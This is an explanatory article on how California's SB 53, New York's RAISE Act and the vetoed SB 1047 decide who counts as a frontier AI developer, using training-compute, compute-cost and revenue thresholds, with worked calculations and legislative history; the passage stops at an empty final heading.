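# Who counts as a frontier AI developer under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: the compute, cost and revenue tests

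## What the two laws do and how training compute is counted

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) regulate companies that train frontier models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models at a given moment. Both laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. They impose three main duties, set out in AGORA's archive copy of the California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The largest developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for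 dangerous capabilities, what they do about them and how they guard unreleased models against theft. Every covered developer must publish a report with each new model, giving its intended uses and any restrictions on it, and the largest must add summaries of their risk assessments. Covered developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as a death after they lose control of a model, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

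Both laws need a rule on who owes duties such as writing a catastrophic-risk framework, because they define an artificial intelligence model so broadly (a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs) that a spam filter would qualify. The California legislature explained in the findings at the start of SB 53 that it wanted a narrower rule to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It added that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that more legislation might then be necessary. In New York, the rule also determines who pays for the office that administers the act. The largest developers share that cost, and they may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that merely buying an AI product does not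 make a business a frontier developer.

### Passage and amendment

*CA SB53* (2025), on the legislation-tracking site LegiScan, records the California bill's last steps, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gives its effective date. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the New York bill from first passage to final text.

- June 2025: the New York legislature passes the RAISE Act.
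- 13 September 2025: the California Senate gives SB 53 its final approval, 29 votes to 8.
- 29 September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 53.
- 19 December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs S8828, the bill that rewrites the RAISE Act.
- 1 January 2027: the RAISE Act takes effect.

New York opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026 to prepare for the last of these dates, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

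Hochul signed the RAISE Act twice because of a New York procedure called a chapter amendment. A bill that the governor signs becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws, and a chapter amendment is a second bill that changes that chapter on terms the governor and the legislature agreed at signing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, written before Hochul acted on the bill, listed this as her third option, besides a plain signature and a veto, and it was the one she chose. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". According to the law firm Davis Polk, her approval depended on the legislature formally passing the agreed changes. The amendment had to pass both chambers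 like any other bill. Its sponsors introduced it on 6 January 2026 and the second chamber passed it on 11 March, so for three months the law Hochul had signed differed from the one everyone expected.

S8828 repealed the whole article that the first bill had created, replaced it with a new one, and postponed the start date to 2027. The earlier text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the amendment eight days later, so the old definitions seem to have been formally in force for about a week.

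New York's definitions exist in three texts: the March 2025 bill as introduced (S6953); the June 2025 version (S6953-B), which the legislature passed and Hochul signed; and the amended act, as rewritten by S8828. California's final text has not changed since September 2025. No federal statute has displaced either law. At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described the main federal attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed agency statement.

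### Operations, and why the total matters

SB 53 and the amended act set their first threshold at 10^26 operations, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition. Engineers usually write FLOP, for floating-point operation; a floating-point number is the computer's form of scientific notation, with some digits and an exponent. The laws also count operations on integers (whole numbers). They don't distinguish between levels of precision, so read literally, multiplying two coarse 8-bit numbers counts as one operation, just as multiplying two 32-bit numbers does, although modern chips do 8-bit multiplication much faster.

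Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The statutory phrase "quantity of computing power" can mislead, because engineers normally use "power" for a rate, and chip makers advertise operations per second. The laws set no limit on speed. If a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a round figure for illustration, 10,000 of them training one model would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 290 days, and 100,000 would reach it in about 29 days. A company that used the larger cluster for the same 29 days to train ten separate models of equal size would use about 10^25 operations on each, a tenth of the threshold.

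That calculation, chips times seconds times sustained speed, is one way to arrive at a total. It requires a record of what the hardware did. The other common method needs only the design of the model and the amount of data:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters, called model weights in the laws, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces into which developers split the training data; in text, a token is typically a word or part of a word. The 6 comes from the two passes a model makes over each token during training. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, for a total of two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error, takes about twice as many operations, adding four more.

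Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters, all active, on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

This is about 6 per cent of the threshold. To bring the same model up to 10^26, the developer would have to train it on some 240 trillion tokens. Now suppose a second developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

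The second model exceeds the compute threshold by a fifth. Model size and the amount of training data count equally in the formula, so a developer can cross the threshold by increasing either or both.

The distinction between active and total parameters matters because many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters. A model with a trillion total parameters, 50 billion of them active for any one token, takes about 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 30 trillion tokens. Using the full trillion in the formula would give 1.8 × 10^26 and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

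The formula is a convention among engineers, and neither law adopts it or prescribes any other method of counting. It leaves out some computation, notably the operations that relate the tokens of a long text to one another. This imprecision doesn't matter for a model at a tenth of the threshold or ten times above it, but for one at 95 per cent it could determine whether the developer has any duties at all. That is presumably why the National Law Review advises companies to keep a memorandum of their "computing assumptions" along with the rest of their reasoning on coverage.

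### Where the operations go

Pre-training is the first stage of training and has traditionally used the most compute. The developer starts with random parameters and trains the model on a broad range of data. For a language model, the task is usually to predict the next token. The two worked examples above are pre-training runs.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often on a small, carefully chosen set of examples, to fit it to a task or a style of answering. It can take very little compute. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^20 operations, roughly one fifteen-thousandth of what its pre-training took.

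In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. This uses compute both to produce the attempts (about two operations per active parameter for each token) and to learn from them (about six), so using the factor of 6 alone underestimates the total. Under both laws, the total includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A developer that spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model, although neither stage alone exceeds the threshold.

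Knowledge distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one, or on the larger one's outputs, so that the smaller one gains similar capabilities. A developer can use it early or late in a model's training. It is awkward for a law that counts operations because the smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability while its own training takes far less compute. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act dealt with this through a separate rule for distilled models, which an article on Mondaq summarises.

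### A test on the model and a test on the company

The 10^26 threshold applies to the amount of arithmetic used to train a single model. Both current laws combine it with a revenue test, which a developer meets if it and the firms that it controls or that share its owner together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The revenue need not come from AI.

The compute test comes before the revenue test. A bank with $50 billion in revenue that trains a modest model to detect fraud has no duties under either law, because it has no frontier model. A start-up that has sold nothing but has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. It must publish the basic report on its model and report safety incidents, but it does not have to publish a safety framework. Only a "large frontier developer", one with revenue above the threshold, must do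 that.

A model's training compute can only grow, so a model that has crossed 10^26 operations stays above that threshold. Revenue is measured anew each calendar year, so a company can enter or leave the upper tier without training anything, because its sales rose or fell or a higher-revenue company bought it.

The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act had no revenue test. It relied on what the compute for training would cost, which measures the scale of the training rather than the company's wealth. In its comparison of the two bills, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that a threshold of $100 million in compute spending could cover a different group of companies from a threshold of $500 million in revenue. For example, a new laboratory with rich investors and no customers can spend $100 million on a training run years before it earns $500 million.

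## Where 10^26 operations and $100 million came from: the 2023 federal order and SB 1047

The figure of 10^26 operations in the state laws came from Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly, general-purpose models whose abilities could also threaten national security (Federal Register, 2023). Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

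A company that was developing such a model, or had shown that it intended to, had to report regularly to the government on its current and planned training activities, including how it protected them against sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour. Until the federal standards agency NIST issued guidance on such tests, the company had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The list did not expressly include the number of operations used in training. Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

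The Secretary was to define which models and clusters these duties covered, and to update the definition regularly. Until then, interim figures applied:

- for models in general, more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training;
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations;
- for clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, in a single data centre with a network faster than 100 gigabits a second.

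Section 4.2 gives no reason for any of these figures, but the first and third are consistent with each other. A cluster running at 10^20 operations a second would reach 10^26 in about twelve days. At a more realistic 40 per cent of its maximum speed, it would take 29 days, the same as the larger cluster in the earlier example. The biological figure is a thousand times lower than the general one, so the drafters evidently did not think that the same amount of compute was equally dangerous in every kind of model.

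A California legislative committee noted in June 2024 that 10^26 operations was roughly ten times what any existing model had used, so the drafters seem to have been targeting future models. The federal order lasted less than fifteen months. President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists as part of the background to his later AI policy.

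### SB 1047 adds a price

By then, State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, had already put the figure in a California bill, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047). Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, noted in 2024 that the bill drew on concepts from the federal order. The bill repeats the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations" and defines a computing cluster by the same speeds, but it omits the order's lower figure for biological models.

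SB 1047 went well beyond reporting. Before training a "covered model", a developer had to adopt a written safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. Because some of these duties began before training, developers needed a definition they could apply in advance.

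The definition changed as the bill moved through the legislature. In the early version that appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, an analysis of the bill, a model could qualify by passing 10^26 operations or by an alternative test of what one could reasonably expect of it. By June 2024 the alternative was gone and the bill had a second condition, which a model had to meet as well as the first. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a newly trained model counted as a covered model if

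- its training used more than 10^26 operations, and
- that amount of compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices at the start of training, as the developer reasonably assessed it.

The second condition covered only the cost of compute, not salaries or data, and used the market rate even for a developer that owned its chips. If each chip again sustains 400 trillion operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, the earlier example of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would need about 83 million chip-hours. At a cloud price of $2 per chip-hour, the compute costs $167 million and the model meets both conditions. At $1, it costs $83 million and the model falls outside the bill. At $1.44 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost $100 million, so at lower prices the cost condition is harder to meet than the compute condition.

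The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047* (2024), presented the bill's cost test as a reassurance to smaller developers. Its first reason for calling the bill's requirements "not onerous" was that they applied only to models costing over $100 million to train, a limit that only the legislature could change. A test based on operations alone cannot give that assurance, because computing tends to get cheaper. A training run that only a giant company can afford today may be within a start-up's budget in a few years, and a fixed operations threshold would then cover the start-up. Under SB 1047, such a run would no longer have been covered once its cost fell to $100 million or less.

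It would have done so whether or not the model was dangerous. The committee acknowledged that if the cost of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million, and models of that size proved broadly capable of causing critical harm, the legislature might have to lower the dollar figure. But the bill would have raised its dollar amounts each year from 2026, in line with California's consumer prices.

The cost of compute also determined the maximum fine for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The limit was 10 per cent of the market cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those limits were about $10 million and $30 million.

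### The threshold for fine-tuned models

Under the bill, fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the compute cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning became the new model's developer. The bill's drafters intended the original developer to remain responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned with less compute.

An earlier version set this threshold at 25 per cent of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that would have been 2.5 × 10^25, close to the later fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25. The two rules diverge for larger models. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the percentage rule would have set the threshold at 2.5 × 10^26, whereas the fixed threshold was only 3 per cent of the original compute.

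The bill made the first developer answerable for fine-tuning with up to nearly a third of the original compute. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against fine-tuning on anything like this scale. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning began to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. According to a leak that the committee treated with caution, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

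The legislature added the $10 million condition between June and August 2024. The condition would rarely have changed what counted as a new covered model. At $2 per chip-hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so cloud prices would have had to fall by three-quarters before it excluded anyone. But the legislature also put the condition into the definition of the copies for which the original developer remained responsible. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million, as almost all would be, seems to have been neither a new covered model nor the original developer's responsibility, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended.

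### Who could change the figures

California's Government Operations Agency was to update the two compute thresholds by regulation by 1 January 2027 and annually afterwards, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint five members, including experts in AI safety and in weapons of mass destruction, and legislative leaders would appoint the other four. If the agency adopted no regulation in time, the original thresholds would continue to apply.

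The agency had to consider how much compute had been used to train models identified as likely to cause critical harm, similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government. The Assembly committee thought the threshold might prove too high or too low. It considered GPT-4, which it placed at about a tenth of the threshold, unlikely to be capable of critical harm, but thought better data and design might one day make a model of that size dangerous. It also thought models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, in which case the regulator would waste time on them while others trained models a hundred times larger.

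The agency could raise the compute threshold more effectively than it could lower it, because it could not change the $100 million cost threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk, newly trained models between 10^25 and 7.2 × 10^25 operations would still have been exempt because they cost less than $100 million. As compute prices fell, $100 million would have bought more operations, so lowering the compute threshold would have had even less effect.

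### The veto and the reply

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) framed the dispute as whether to base regulation on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. He thought the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so.

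He also thought they covered too much. The bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, but he did not object to regulating before a catastrophe or to California acting alone.

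His first objection has some force against the final text of SB 1047, which had no lower threshold for any specialised kind of model, whereas the federal order had at least one. His second objection is weaker if the concern is catastrophic misuse, because a general-purpose model that can help make a weapon can do so whatever most of its customers use it for.

*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, collected replies from the bill's sponsors, which mostly concerned the consequences of having no law. Wiener said that AI companies' voluntary commitments were unenforceable and that the veto left the companies without binding restrictions. He said the governor had contradicted himself by faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and he called the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis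 "patently absurd". Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations, argued that catastrophic threats could emerge quickly and that the veto was a gamble with public safety. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the technology industry's influence.

None of them addressed the point about small models. Instead, the senator's office listed among the bill's merits that it covered "only the most powerful AI systems", those costing over $100 million to train.

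### Four kinds of threshold

After the veto, Newsom convened experts as the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to study the evidence he had found missing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the group's final report, appeared in June 2025. The group defined a threshold as a simple decision rule that places more scrutiny on whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. It distinguished four kinds of threshold by what they measure and found a precedent for each in other areas of regulation.

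| Kind of threshold | Example for AI | Precedent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees | Partial exemption from workplace-injury records for firms with at most 10 employees |
| Cost-level | Cost of the compute used to develop the model | Clean Air Act permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year |
| Model-level | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products |
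| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | Extra EU duties for online platforms with 45 million monthly users |

The working group classed training compute as a cost-level measure, whether a law counts it in operations or in dollars. By that classification, SB 1047's two thresholds were of the same kind. The cost test could exempt developers as prices fell, but it added no information about what a model could do or how many people relied on it.

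The working group started from the principle that a threshold should match the law's purpose. Lawmakers who want to protect start-ups can use headcount or revenue. If they want to prevent the misuse of particular capabilities, they can test models for them, and if they fear large-scale disruption, they can look at how widely people use a model. Compute serves none of these purposes directly. Lawmakers use it as a proxy for capability, misuse risk or later harm, largely for practical reasons.

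One practical advantage of using training compute is that a developer can estimate it when drawing up a budget, whereas it can test a model only once the model exists and count users only after release. A law can hardly require a company to handle training data carefully if the company learns only after release that the law applies to it. Compute is also practical to measure. Disagreement over how to measure a quantity can stall a law, and the working group considered the methods for measuring compute fairly authoritative.

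Training compute is harder for outsiders to check than capability. They can rerun a capability test on a released model, but they may need to monitor the developer's computing resources to verify training compute. Citing an earlier AI policy in New York, the working group warned that a law may fail when companies alone decide whether it applies to them. SB 1047 would have carried some of this risk because it relied on the developer's reasonable assessment of cost.

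The report's advice on developer-level thresholds was mostly negative. The working group cautioned against customary business measures that ignore how the AI industry works. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had shown that a small organisation could build a highly influential model, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might look small by headcount. A test of company size could miss such developers while catching huge firms in other industries that were only trying out AI.

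The working group also advised against using training compute alone. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) noted that the group still thought compute might be the "most attractive option" for lawmakers. Its model for combining measures was the EU's AI Act, which sets a default threshold of 10^25 operations but also lets the regulator consider a model's parameters, data, energy use, test results and number of users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to risky models below the threshold. The working group also wanted legislatures to have a way to update the numbers and to replace the measures they chose.

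The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on a draft of the report, agreed that compute combined with other measures was preferable to developer-level thresholds for the time being. It warned that more efficient algorithms, distillation and greater use of compute after training could all make a threshold obsolete, so it wanted definitions that a government could update quickly and often.

The working group did not settle on a single formula, so the legislature had to choose one. By July 2025, SB 53 had a threshold of 10^26 operations and no cost test, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). To spare smaller start-ups, the committee proposed adding a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue, the same sum SB 1047 had applied to the cost of compute. Revenue is a developer-level measure, and the working group had warned against using generic measures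 of that kind, but the committee proposed using it only in combination with compute.

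## New York's first test: what the compute would cost

New York's legislators adopted the two conditions that had defined a covered model in SB 1047. The March 2025 bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), classed an AI model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. The June 2025 version kept both figures. A separate clause covered some cheaper models distilled from frontier models.

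The meaning of "compute cost" changed, although the figures stayed the same. The Senate printed amended texts on 3 June and 9 June, and both chambers passed the second on 12 June, according to Open States' bill tracker, *S 6953* (2025). The Assembly had received its own version on 5 March (Open States, *A 6453*, 2025). The New York State Senate's copy of that version defines compute cost in the same words as the March Senate bill, so the original wording dates from early March at the latest.

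The Senate's texts differ in several ways that affect either the cost calculation or its consequences.

| Provision | March 2025 bill | Print of 3 June (S6953-A) | June 2025 version (S6953-B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to include | All compute "used in training a model" | All compute "used in training a model" | Compute used in "the final training run" |
| Prices to apply | Average market prices | Average published market prices | Average published market prices |
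| Duty before a first qualifying training run | Write a safety protocol, publish it and send it to the attorney general | Write a safety protocol and send it to the state's homeland security division | None |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | 5% of total compute cost, then 15% for later violations | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Models with no connection to New York | No express exclusion | Excluded | Excluded |

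Under the March bill, compute cost determined both who had duties and how large the penalties could be, and developers had to report the figure every year. The maximum penalties were 5 per cent and 15 per cent of the total compute cost of a developer's frontier models. The New York State Senate's print of 3 June dropped the reporting duty and replaced these percentages with fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million. The two methods give the same limits for a developer with a total compute cost of $200 million. For a developer with a total of $1 billion, the March limits would have been $50 million and $150 million, five times the later ones.

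### From a frontier model to a large developer

The RAISE Act placed its duties on a "large developer". In the June 2025 version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), this meant a person that

- had trained at least one frontier model, and
- had spent over $100 million in compute costs, in aggregate, on training frontier models.

The aggregate test counts only the compute cost of training frontier models, not a company's whole training budget. A company that trains ten models at a compute cost of $90 million each has spent $900 million, but its aggregate is zero because none of the ten is a frontier model. A company that trains a single model with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of $101 million immediately becomes a large developer, because that one model also takes it past the aggregate threshold.

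The aggregate test therefore adds almost nothing for models that qualify on their own operations and cost. It matters for distilled models, which could qualify at a much lower cost. The March bill and the 3 June print also required a large developer to have trained a frontier model costing more than $5 million. That requirement was likewise redundant except for distilled models, and the legislature moved the figure into the distillation clause on 9 June.

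The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* described the act as covering any model that cost at least $100 million in compute. This reasonably summarizes the legislature's aim but leaves out the operations test. Depending on chip prices, a model can cost well over $100 million and still use fewer than 10^26 operations.

"Person" included individuals, companies, joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert", but not government bodies. Two companies that split a $150 million training run equally would therefore have struggled to argue that each had spent only $75 million. The March bill went further. It required courts to disregard the structure of affiliated companies and hold them jointly liable if they had unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and this would prevent the state from recovering penalties. That rule was still in the 3 June print but not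 in the June 2025 version.

Neither part of the developer test had a time limit, so a company that had once trained a qualifying model remained a large developer even if it trained nothing for the next five years. But the duty to write a safety protocol and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models applied only to frontier models, so each later model still had to qualify individually. A large developer that released a small model trained for $2 million would normally have had no duties for that model.

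The March bill also required anyone setting out to train a model that would make them a large developer to write a safety protocol before starting, although the protocol could omit the detailed testing procedures. The June version removed this duty, so a start-up could train its first frontier model without any obligation under the act and had to have a protocol and safeguards in place only before deploying it. "Deploying" included using the model as well as offering it to others, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

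### Universities and buyers

Accredited colleges and universities were not large developers "to the extent" that they were engaging in academic research, so a university that trained a frontier model as a commercial product could still be a large developer. The Center for AI Safety noted that commercial spin-outs were not exempt either.

The exemption for universities could have mattered even though few of them could pay $100 million for a training run. Compute cost was based on market prices, so a university that received free time on a company's chips could have reached the cost threshold without paying anything. A public university may not have needed the exemption, since the definition of "person" covered only nongovernmental organisations.

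The act also made the recipient of a frontier model the large developer if the previous developer transferred full intellectual property rights in the model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights. The sale price didn't matter. If a laboratory trained a model at a compute cost of $150 million and sold all its rights to a bank for $20 million, the bank would become the large developer, even if it had never trained a model, and would take on the duties for the one it bought.

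If the laboratory keeps the right to license the model to other customers, the transfer is incomplete and the duties stay with the laboratory. A company that pays for access to a model, or downloads its weights under a licence, does not acquire full rights, so doing either would not have made it a large developer.

The text does not explicitly cover a university that trains a frontier model for research and then sells it. Read literally, the transfer rule applies whenever any "person" transfers full rights in a frontier model, even if that person was not a large developer. Under that reading, a company that bought the model outright from a private university would have taken on the duties from which the university was exempt. The opposite reading would have let companies avoid the act by buying models from academic laboratories, which the legislature is very unlikely to have wanted.

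### What counted as compute cost

The June 2025 version defined compute cost as "the cost incurred to pay for compute used in the final training run". The developer had to calculate it from average published US cloud computing prices at the start of training, and the figure was whatever "the person doing the training" reasonably assessed it to be.

As under SB 1047, the required method of calculation makes compute cost independent of what a developer actually spent, although the phrase "cost incurred" suggests otherwise. Suppose three companies each use 70 million hours of the same chip's time to train a model. One rents the chips at the market rate, another bought them years ago and now pays mainly for electricity, and the third borrows them from an investor for free. All three have the same compute cost. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a law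 firm's summary, gives both $100 million tests without this definition, so a reader could easily mistake them for limits on actual spending.

The aggregate test is whether a developer "has spent" over $100 million in compute costs, so the company with the borrowed chips could argue that it had spent nothing. That argument looks weak because the Act based its definition of "compute costs" on market prices, but more careful drafting would have avoided the word "spent".

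The phrase "final training run", which first appeared on 9 June, excludes runs that fail. If a developer gets 60 per cent of the way through a $100 million run, finds the model has stopped improving and starts again from random parameters, it uses $160 million worth of compute in total. The March wording, "compute used in training a model", could have covered the full amount. Under the June wording the cost is $100 million, which does not exceed the threshold.

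The June wording also leaves out the experiments a developer runs beforehand, typically on smaller models, to choose a design and data mixture. The March wording may not have covered these either, because a small trial model is arguably a different model from the one the developer releases. The change therefore mattered most for failed runs and models trained in several stages.

Neither text specifies how to treat the stages. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. At $140 million per 10^26 operations, the figure derived below, the pre-training costs $84 million and the reinforcement learning $70 million. If the "final training run" means the whole process that produced the finished weights, the compute cost is $154 million and the model meets the cost test. The model doesn't meet the test if the phrase means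 only the main pre-training run, at $84 million, or only the last stage, at $70 million, as a very literal reader might take it.

The operations test applied to a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and did not include the words "final training run". The model in this example used 1.1 × 10^26. The two tests may therefore have covered different amounts of compute, because the operations test included reinforcement learning and the cost test did not. The broad reading avoids this inconsistency and fits the act's purpose better, but the legislature could have removed the ambiguity with a definition.

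The instruction to use *published* prices first appeared in the Senate's print of 3 June. It let developers and the attorney general use the same prices, since anyone can look up a cloud company's advertised rates but few people know what a large customer has negotiated. It probably also raised the calculated cost, because large customers usually pay less than the advertised rate. If the advertised rate for a chip is $3 an hour and a large customer pays $2, the calculated cost of a training run is 50% higher at the published price.

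"Average" is less helpful, because the act did not specify what to average. Cloud companies charge different rates for different chips and offer discounts to customers who commit for a year or more. A developer could average the prices of the chip it used, which seems the natural approach, or the prices of all chips suitable for training. Some companies train models on chips they designed themselves, and if no cloud company rents out those chips, the developer has to choose comparable ones.

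Prices at the start of training applied to the whole run. A developer could therefore calculate the cost in advance, and a model could not drop below the threshold later because computing had become cheaper. But two developers could train identical models and only one of the models would count as a frontier model. If a run takes 70 million chip-hours, a developer that starts in January at $1.50 an hour has a compute cost of $105 million, which is above the threshold. Another that starts in July at $1.40 an hour has a cost of $98 million, which is below it.

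Finally, the June version left the developer to assess its own compute cost. It had to do so "reasonably", so the attorney general could have challenged an absurd figure in court. But a developer with several defensible ways of averaging prices could have chosen one that kept it below the threshold, and it would not have had to show anyone the calculation.

### The price of 10^26 operations

To convert operations into dollars, a developer needs to know how many hours of chip time the training takes and what an hour costs:

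compute cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × hourly price

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do in a second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip sustains in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend part of a training run waiting for data or for one another. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

Take Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for training AI models, with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Assume that it sustains 40 per cent of this and rents for $2 an hour. The calculation for 10^26 operations then goes as follows:

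- Operations per second: 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10^14
- Operations per hour: 3.96 × 10^14 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10^18
- Chip-hours needed: 10^26 ÷ (1.42 × 10^18) ≈ 70 million
- Compute cost: 70 million × $2 ≈ $140 million

On these assumptions, any model that passes the operations test also passes the cost test, so the act in effect has a single threshold of 10^26 operations.

The result depends on how efficiently the developer uses its chips. If the developer raises utilisation from 40 to 60 per cent, the same training takes 47 million chip-hours and costs $94 million. The model is then no longer a frontier model, even though training it took the same number of operations. Lower precision has a similar effect. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, so a developer that trained entirely in 8-bit, still at 40 per cent utilisation, could complete 10^26 operations for about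 $70 million. Lower precision can therefore change the result of the cost test but not of the operations test.

Newer chips can lower the cost even when they are more expensive to rent. Suppose a later chip has a peak speed of 2,250 trillion operations a second, a little over twice that of the H100, and also runs at 40 per cent utilisation. It does 3.24 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 31 million chip-hours. That costs $123 million at an assumed price of $4 an hour, or $93 million at $3 an hour, which is still 50 per cent more than the hourly price of an H100.

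The table applies the two tests to models of different sizes, using the H100 at $2 an hour and the newer chip at $3.

| Chip | Training operations | Compute cost | More than 10^26 operations? | More than $100 million? | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8 × 10^25 | $112 million | No | Yes | No |
| H100 | 1.2 × 10^26 | $169 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newer chip | 8 × 10^25 | $74 million | No | No | No |
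| Newer chip | 1.05 × 10^26 | $97 million | Yes | No | No |
| Newer chip | 1.2 × 10^26 | $111 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Because a model had to pass both tests, the effective threshold was the greater of 10^26 operations and the number of operations that $100 million would buy. With the H100 at $2 an hour, $100 million buys fewer than 10^26 operations, so the threshold is 10^26. With the newer chip at $3, it buys 1.08 × 10^26, so that is the threshold. If the newer chip's price fell to $1.50, the threshold would rise to about 2.2 × 10^26, and each further halving of the price would double it again. As prices fell, the act would have exempted larger and larger models without any decision by the legislature or a regulator.

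### Whether cost was a good test

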